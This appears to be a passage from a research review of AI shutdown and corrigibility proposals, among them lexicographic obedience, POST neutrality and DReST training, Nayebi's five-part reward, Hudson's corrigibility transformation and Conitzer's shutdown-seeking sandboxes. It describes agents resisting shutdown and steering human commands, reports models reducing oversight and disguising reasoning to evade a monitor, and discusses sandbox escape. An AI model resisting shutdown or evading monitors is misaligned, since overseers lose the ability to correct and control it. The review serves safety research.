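The bonus has to exceed anything the machine could gain by disobeying. Suppose disobedience gains up to 10 units per task and the bonus, γ, is 25. The machine obeys when two tasks are at stake, because it could gain only 20, but it may disobey when there are three, because it could gain 30. Any finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus makes the machine useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so an obedient machine could no longer tell good work from bad.

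Benavoli and colleagues therefore split the utility into two parts with a strict order. The machine first compares options by whether they comply with the command and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of task reward can outweigh the command. These preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

The fixed payoff for shutdown that Soares and colleagues examined in 2015 also had to be larger for more valuable tasks. Carey and Everitt's results on indifference likewise require a large enough penalty for failing to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues show why no single number is large enough for every set of tasks.

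This solves only the obedience part of the shutdown problem, though Benavoli and colleagues write that it solves the whole problem. In their model, the human's command is fixed before the machine acts, and the machine can only follow or disobey it. If the machine will comply either way, the first part of its utility is the same whether or not the human tells it to stop, so its preference between the two depends on the task. If the task is worth 10 when the machine continues and 0 when it stops, a machine that could influence the command would have a reason to prevent it. Thornley's First Theorem predicts this, since it also covers agents with lexicographic preferences, such as the law-abiding agent in the previous section. Benavoli and colleagues say they prove Thornley's results again, but their version is narrower because it leaves out the machine's influence on the command.

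Benavoli and colleagues model only the later of the two decisions in Carey and Everitt's diagram, the response to the request. The causal framework would have made the omission visible, because adding the machine's earlier decision creates a path from that decision through the request to the value of the task, so the machine can have an incentive to control the request.

Strict priority is also a problem when the machine is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if "do not kill" outranked everything else, a machine might never drive, because driving always carries some risk. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a machine that ranked its options first by the chance of complying would give up any amount of useful work to make a future stop command slightly more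 likely to reach it.

They also reply to a list of criticisms that closely matches Neth's. They answer the objection that machines lack perfect access to human preferences by saying that their model includes human error. This concedes Neth's main point, because their theorem shows that when people make errors, waiting is optimal only under certain conditions. They accept that Garber and colleagues' work undermines their guarantees, and leave the problem for future research.

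### Machines that defer alone but not together

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether machines that would each defer when alone will also defer when there are several. Their opening example is two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. The table gives one system's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image.

| This system's choice | The other acts | The other waits | The other is off |
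|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the other system is off, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 4, so each system would defer if it were alone. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither gains by switching, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Both acting is also an equilibrium, because if one system acts, the other does better by acting too. Waiting is the better choice for a system that thinks the other has less than a 2/3 chance of acting. Agrawal and colleagues count a group as failing to defer if even one equilibrium contains a machine that prefers not to wait. This standard is strict, since in this example the systems can also reach an equilibrium where both wait and each gets twice as much as when both act.

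The example relies on rivalry between the countries. In the formal model, both machines and the human receive the same payoff, though the machines may have different beliefs about it. Agrawal and colleagues first derive a simple rule for a single machine. Suppose its belief about the action's utility follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how error-prone the human is. The machine then waits if and only if

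|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The original paper had plotted this boundary and given a more complicated condition for it.

If the combined value of the machines' actions is the sum of their separate values, machines that defer alone also defer together, however many there are. The other machines' contribution is the same whichever option a machine chooses, so it cancels out. If the values don't add up this way, machines that defer alone may not defer together. With σ and β both equal to 1, a machine defers when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so one with μ = 0.4 defers when it is alone. If two machines' actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, then once the other machine acts, this machine's action adds 0.55 on average. That is above 0.5, so it acts too.

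This last step repeats the original game, applied to what one machine's action adds to the other's. The result also depends on whether the human makes mistakes. When a machine waits, a rational human who knows the payoffs can choose the best outcome still available, so waiting is at least as good as acting, whatever the other machine does. Agrawal and colleagues state this for machines that are certain of the payoffs. Since it holds for every possible set of payoffs, it also holds for uncertain machines. Adding more machines therefore does not by itself invalidate the original theorem in the model with shared payoffs.

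Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned situations with many machines but did not analyse them. Agrawal and colleagues know of only one earlier work on the question, a 2025 paper by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop that covers two simpler cases.

### Which of the results are new

Agrawal and colleagues do not cite the causal work on incentives, and Neth does not discuss it. Both sets of results depend on how large an error rate or an expected benefit is, which a causal diagram does not show, so the causal work would have helped them less than it would have helped Benavoli and colleagues. The graphical test of Everitt and colleagues also covers only a single decision, whereas Agrawal and colleagues need to know how each machine responds to the other.

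| Result | Premise dropped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Garber and colleagues on private information | The human knows everything relevant that the machine knows | New result, with an extension of the original theorem |
| Neth on misleading answers | The human's answer is always right | Rederivation of results from 2016 and 2017 |
| Neth on refusing information | The machine always values free information | New argument, but it applies only if the machine can overrule the answer |
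| Benavoli and colleagues on waiting | The machine's beliefs are simply given, not learned from choices | Rederivation, with credit |
| Benavoli and colleagues on stop commands | A single number can measure both obedience and task success | New result about obedience, but not about influencing the command |
| Agrawal and colleagues on groups | There is only one machine | Extension |

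## Recent designs for agents that accept shutdown and the earlier work behind them

In the off-switch game, whether a machine waits for a human decision depends on its beliefs and on how often people make mistakes. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed goals that would lead an agent to accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty about what people want. Elliott Thornley proposes agents with no preference about how long they run. Aran Nayebi ranks deference above the task, Rubi Hudson rewards the agent for accepting changes to its goal, and Vincent Conitzer makes shutdown the agent's main aim. All four researchers build on older work, but not always the work they credit.

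### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes a third line of defence, for agents that developers have failed both to align with human preferences and to make reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims are hard to define. Resisting shutdown, for example, includes avoiding it by manipulating the user but not by satisfying the user. Thornley looks for a condition that doesn't depend on such judgments.

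Under POST (preferences only between same-length trajectories), a trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

Thornley argues that the agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. His reasoning is that outside simple environments, no action makes any length of time before shutdown certain or impossible, so every option is a lottery over the same possible lengths. A competent agent, he argues, will not use resources to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as a customer with no favourite among the flavours on a spinning wheel will not bribe the ice cream seller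 to bias the wheel.

Thornley calls the resulting property Neutrality. In his example, an agent that only wants paperclips can give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely.

| Option | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Probability of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

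An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown. The proposal's main attraction is that the agent does this even though its goal is badly wrong.

Neutrality gives no verdict when one option is better for short histories and another for long ones. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Thornley adds conditions that make utilities comparable across lengths and derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. The agent chooses X over Y if

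Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths *l*. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can give some lengths more weight by adjusting the utility scales, but nothing the agent does can change the weights. It behaves like a person who is certain that they cannot affect their chance of dying at any moment.

The argument applies only when the agent must give something up to resist shutdown. Thornley describes an exception, in which an agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the off button because that is the most convenient site. He proposes having several independent ways of stopping the agent. A neutral agent also won't give anything up to repair a broken off button unless its preferences between same-length histories favour repairs, because repair, like resistance, only shifts probability between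 lengths. POST therefore falls short of corrigibility, and Thornley aims only for shutdown.

### POST and the indifference methods

Most of the ideas behind POST come from decision theory. Thornley drops the assumption of complete preferences and compares POST to the view in population ethics that two populations can be compared only if they are the same size. He cites the power-seeking theorems in a footnote, but his proofs don't use them.

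Thornley also contrasts POST with the compensating terms of Armstrong and Koen Holtman. Agents with compensating terms act as if shutdown will never come, whereas a neutral agent acts as if it cannot affect the timing of shutdown. If early shutdown has a weight of 0.9 in the investment example, the neutral agent takes the dollar, because that scores 1 and investing scores only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. An agent that acts as if shutdown will never come would invest.

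Taylor's causal indifference, which adds up expected utilities with and without a shutdown request, is closer to POST. Neutrality+ is also a weighted sum over outcomes with and without early shutdown, and the agent cannot change the weights. Thornley cites the paper in which Carey and Everitt analyse causal indifference, but only in a footnote on corrigibility, and he does not compare causal indifference with his own rule.

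Causal indifference sets the shutdown instruction by intervention, whereas Neutrality+ conditions on the length of the history, which allows a version of the old coin problem. In Thornley's example, the agent has made $2 and can earn $3 more if a coin lands a certain way, but in that case people will probably shut it down first. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only if the coin lands that way. Long histories then include the extra $3 more often, which raises their average value from 2.50 to 3.33. Short histories are still worth 2, so the agent builds the robot.

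Thornley replies that building such a robot would cost something. With equal weights, a cost above about 42 cents would deter the agent. The agent also has no reason to pay extra to hide the robot, so people would probably notice it. Intervening to fix the length without changing the odds of the coin would remove the incentive altogether, because a long history would be worth an average of 3.50 with or without the robot. But Thornley derives Neutrality+ from conditional lotteries, so this repair would need a new argument from POST.

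### Training with DReST

*Towards shutdownable agents* tests a way of training agents to satisfy POST. An agent plays the same small game many times in a row without remembering its earlier choices, and earns less for repeating a length it has chosen often. The reward function, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), pays

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

for a coin of value *c* in round *i*. Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, *k* is the number of available lengths and *m* is the most it could collect at that length.

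Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two rounds. If it collects every coin in round three, it earns a reward of 0.9 for choosing the long one again and 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for choosing the short one. An agent with a memory could alternate between the two. Thornley and other colleagues proved in an earlier paper that an agent without a memory does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as it can at whichever length it chose.

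Cullen and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents on 976 grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown, then tested them on 200 new grids. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in the episode length it chose. Neutrality is how evenly the agent chooses between episode lengths. Agents with ordinary training scored 0 on neutrality.

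| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The DReST agents were less useful than the others on the training grids but more useful on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids. On 1,000 test prompts, the language model chose the best long history 436 times and the best short one 564 times.

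Another test used 100 prompts in which the language model could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The model with ordinary training did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time. This is an improvement, but it is close to the 50% expected of a model that treats the two options as histories of different lengths and chooses between them at random, as POST requires. Thornley's case for safety depends on the model leaving the overseer alone every time. That behavior would follow from Neutrality+, which Cullen and colleagues leave for later work to test.

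The DReST papers cite the power-seeking theorems as motivation. The only other thing they credit to Turner and colleagues, in a footnote, is the earlier paper's use of capitals to mark formal concepts.

### Whether neutrality costs too much

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that POST carries a high safety tax, meaning it gives up a lot of performance for safety. He imagines a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off having kept the money. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly works out what is best for each possible length of its run and ignores its ability to extend the run. In one of Thorstad's grids, pressing the delay button extends the game from two steps to five. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so there is no limit to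 what it might lose.

Thornley had anticipated a similar charge in a footnote. The tax dodger makes a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. A POST agent has no preference between a long history and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality, but Thorstad's main complaint is about lost performance, and the agent's users may well prefer the longer history.

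One of Thornley's examples shows how large the loss can be. An agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 later if it is still running. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, against 1% for honest work. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which is a good answer for petty theft but a poor one for harm that nobody can undo.

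Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable. An agent that would use resources to extend its run whenever this was useful would also use them to avoid shutdown, which is why Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each length. Users who want more work from a neutral agent can leave it running. A neutral agent also keeps some kinds of self-protection. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a neutral robot still has reason to wait for traffic to clear before it crosses a road. Whether POST is worth the remaining loss of usefulness depends mainly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments have not shown that such resistance is likely.

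### Nayebi's five components

Nayebi takes more from the earlier formal work than Thornley does. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five components, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. Deference gives +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Switch access gives a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
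3. Truthfulness gives +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact gives a penalty for changing a set of other measures of the world.
5. The task gives an ordinary reward within fixed limits.

Nayebi uses Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, with messages that can be true or false. Unlike the machine in the original game, Nayebi's agent always waits, because waiting is worth more to it than everything else it could gain. The theorem showing that the agent defers is therefore little more than a restatement of its design.

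An agent that says nothing gets the full score for truthfulness, so only the task component gives it a reason to share what it knows. In the file-deletion example, an agent that always waits gets half as much on average if it doesn't report the type of code.

The low-impact component of Nayebi's design adapts attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020. The method gives an agent some auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. If the agent could achieve 5 and 8 on two such goals after doing nothing, and 9 and 8 after some action, the average change is 2. Gains count as much as losses, so the method discourages the agent from seeking power. Nayebi therefore draws on this method rather than on Turner's power-seeking theorems.

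Nayebi changes the method by calculating the penalty from the agent's beliefs, because his agent cannot see the whole state. He also compares the expected values of the auxiliary measures one step later, instead of how well the agent could pursue each goal from then on. One version of his paper treats doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it was, so the agent could be penalized for changes it had not caused. The 2026 workshop version instead uses how the world would have developed anyway as the basis for comparison.

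The ranking depends on gaps between the weights α₁ to α₅:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,
α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅.

Here *B* is the maximum size of the task reward, and |c| is in effect the smallest penalty for an action with too much impact. Designers must know both. If *B* is 10 and α₅ is 1, α₄ must exceed 200 when the smallest penalty is 0.1, and 20,000 when it is 0.001. The first inequality has no term for switch access, so it is sufficient only if waiting never makes the switch less likely to work. The combination, which Nayebi calls lexicographic, is a weighted sum that acts as a strict ranking within these limits. Limiting the task reward avoids the problem that Benavoli and colleagues found with finite bonuses for obedience.

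Nayebi also allows for errors in what the agent has learned. The probability of a failure in a single round is at most

C(ε₁ + 4ε₂),

where ε₁ is the utility lost through poor planning, ε₂ is the error in the learned utility, and *C* is smaller when the gaps between the weights are wider. With *B* = 1, |c| = 0.5 and weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, *C* is 3.2. Errors of just 0.01 in both places then guarantee only that failures happen at most 16% of the time. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but this theorem needs the learned utility to be nearly right in every possible history, including those that never came up in training.

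To prove that the design benefits the human on average, Nayebi then applies Carey and Everitt's earlier result that shutdown instructability guarantees a benefit. Shutdown instructability has three conditions. He proves that the agent is obedient, but assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average.

In his introduction, he criticises the causal work for assuming access to "an explicit human utility baseline". But in his own result, he defines vigilance, caution and the benefit in terms of the utilities in the task component. If that component is the human's true utility, he has assumed what he says designers lack. If it is only an approximation, the theorem guarantees a good score on the approximation, which may not be good for the human.

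### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) treats shutdown as one kind of goal update and describes a way to turn almost any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates. The designer first lets the agent refuse any update without giving anything up, so the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to block one. The designer then rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused all updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent gets this reward as soon as it chooses an action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect them.

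In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile where a shutdown request may arrive to reach its target. It can first take a detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, a request arrives half the time and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
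| Take the detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

The agent goes straight both before and after the transformation, but it accepts shutdown only after it. Hudson reports that the method worked in gridworlds. In an experiment with language models, a version of the method written into the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

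Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original, but the proof compares performance only up to the first update request. Until then, the agent plans as if no update will ever happen, so it has no reason to prepare for one. This is the effective disbelief that Soares and colleagues found in their own design. An agent with Hudson's basic goal, given the first section's choice between two control programs for construction machinery, would write the one that cannot halt, then accept its own shutdown while the machines keep running. Hudson's extension for agents that create other agents initially assumes that designers know which actions would create agents that resist updates.

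Hudson says the transformation meets all the 2015 conditions except the one about successors, which the extension covers. He contrasts it with the off-switch game, where the machine must already be trying to maximise a human's utility, and with safe interruptibility, which he says needs a model that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal. He says Holtman's correction term has a similar problem. Hudson claims to meet only the obedience condition of Carey and Everitt's three, and leaves vigilance and caution to depend on the original goal.

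The closest predecessor of Hudson's method is the causal indifference algorithm, though he doesn't compare the two. Like his method, the first half of that algorithm calculates an action's value as if no shutdown request will arrive. The second half measures how well things go after a request, which Hudson replaces with a fixed bonus. His basic agent therefore lacks the reason a causally indifferent agent has to avoid creating subagents that won't obey, so it needs the extension. However, Hudson's agent can actually refuse an update, so it can learn the value of refusing from experience, without a causal model or a separate utility function for shutdown.

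Hudson also criticises POST for treating a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. This is an overstatement, because a neutral agent gives each possible length a fixed weight and does not assume that it will survive. Before any command arrives, the criticism fits Hudson's own agent better, which is rewarded as if every update will fail.

### Agents that want to be shut down

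*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of doing useful work. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that limit what it can affect. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and outside it is an easy-to-use off button. A system too weak to escape does its work because it can't reach the button, while a dangerously capable one escapes and switches itself off. For example, designers could set up a website that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it, so that gaining free access to the internet would end the run. Conitzer compares the arrangement to a tripwire that the system aims to trigger.

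The idea of an agent that seeks shutdown goes back at least to a 2016 paper by Martin, Everitt and Hutter. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes their agent as one whose rewards are always negative, except in a "death" state where the reward is zero. With a reward of −1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.9, staying on forever is worth −10 and shutting down is worth 0. The agent shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

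Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson addressed that weakness in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025). Conitzer credits them with both main ways to get work from such a system. One is to set it up so that dangerous capabilities give it access to an off button, and the other is to offer it shutdown in exchange for completing tasks. Conitzer himself works out the nested sandboxes, the conditions under which the scheme might be provably safe, and the many ways it could fail.

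A system might delay shutting down to make sure the shutdown succeeds, or create other AI systems to check that it stays off. It might cause great damage if that were the quickest way to shut down, a danger that Soares and colleagues had already noted for large shutdown payoffs. Conitzer's main safeguard is to make escape easier than any harmful route. If a system could manipulate people but not escape the inner sandbox, he would consider that sandbox too strong. This safeguard requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability and provide an easier exit.

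A system's owners could also gradually remove the safeguard by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system each time it shuts itself down. If a useful system ran for years before it found a way out, people might already depend on it. Conitzer's proposal drops the requirement that an agent should not cause its own shutdown, so it solves a different problem from the one Soares and colleagues posed.

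### Whether Holtman's proofs were ignored

Koen Holtman, who wrote *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), complained in a forum comment that the failed design of 2015 started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. He says that Soares and colleagues proved only that one approach fails, and that his own *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) worked out Armstrong's method in full, with proofs. He is right about what Soares and colleagues proved, since their 2015 theorems concern particular ways of combining two utility functions.

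The newer papers discuss Holtman's work only briefly. Thornley's reference list includes his 2019 paper, under the date of its 2020 revision, but not the one Holtman considers the full solution. Hudson gives him one sentence. Cullen and colleagues cite him in the text, but a formatting error leaves him out of the web version's reference list. Nayebi's introduction discusses indifference methods and names only Armstrong. Conitzer mentions designs that let people shut an agent down but does not discuss them individually, and his own proposal does not need a compensating term.

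The way these papers describe Holtman's results is a bigger problem than how often they cite him. Thornley writes that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands, but cites the 2015 paper, which could not have examined an agent that Holtman described four years later. Holtman reports the opposite in his abstract, where he writes that his agents develop an incentive to protect key parts of the mechanism that makes them corrigible, at least in environments without strong hostile forces. His model also covers agents that can reason about changes to their own utility function, so Hudson's one-sentence claim that the method needs a restricted model requires more argument.

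Thornley also fairly criticizes Holtman for specifying a utility function without giving a method for training a system to have it. A proof about an agent with a known utility function does not solve that problem. Holtman accepts that people can still only speculate about how hard it will be to make a real, highly capable system corrigible.

Holtman has also changed his explanation of the 2015 failure. He used to blame it partly on a model in which nothing in the world could alter the agent's decision procedure. He now thinks the main mistake was using a conditional probability instead of a causal counterfactual. Taylor had already made that correction by 2016 with causal indifference.
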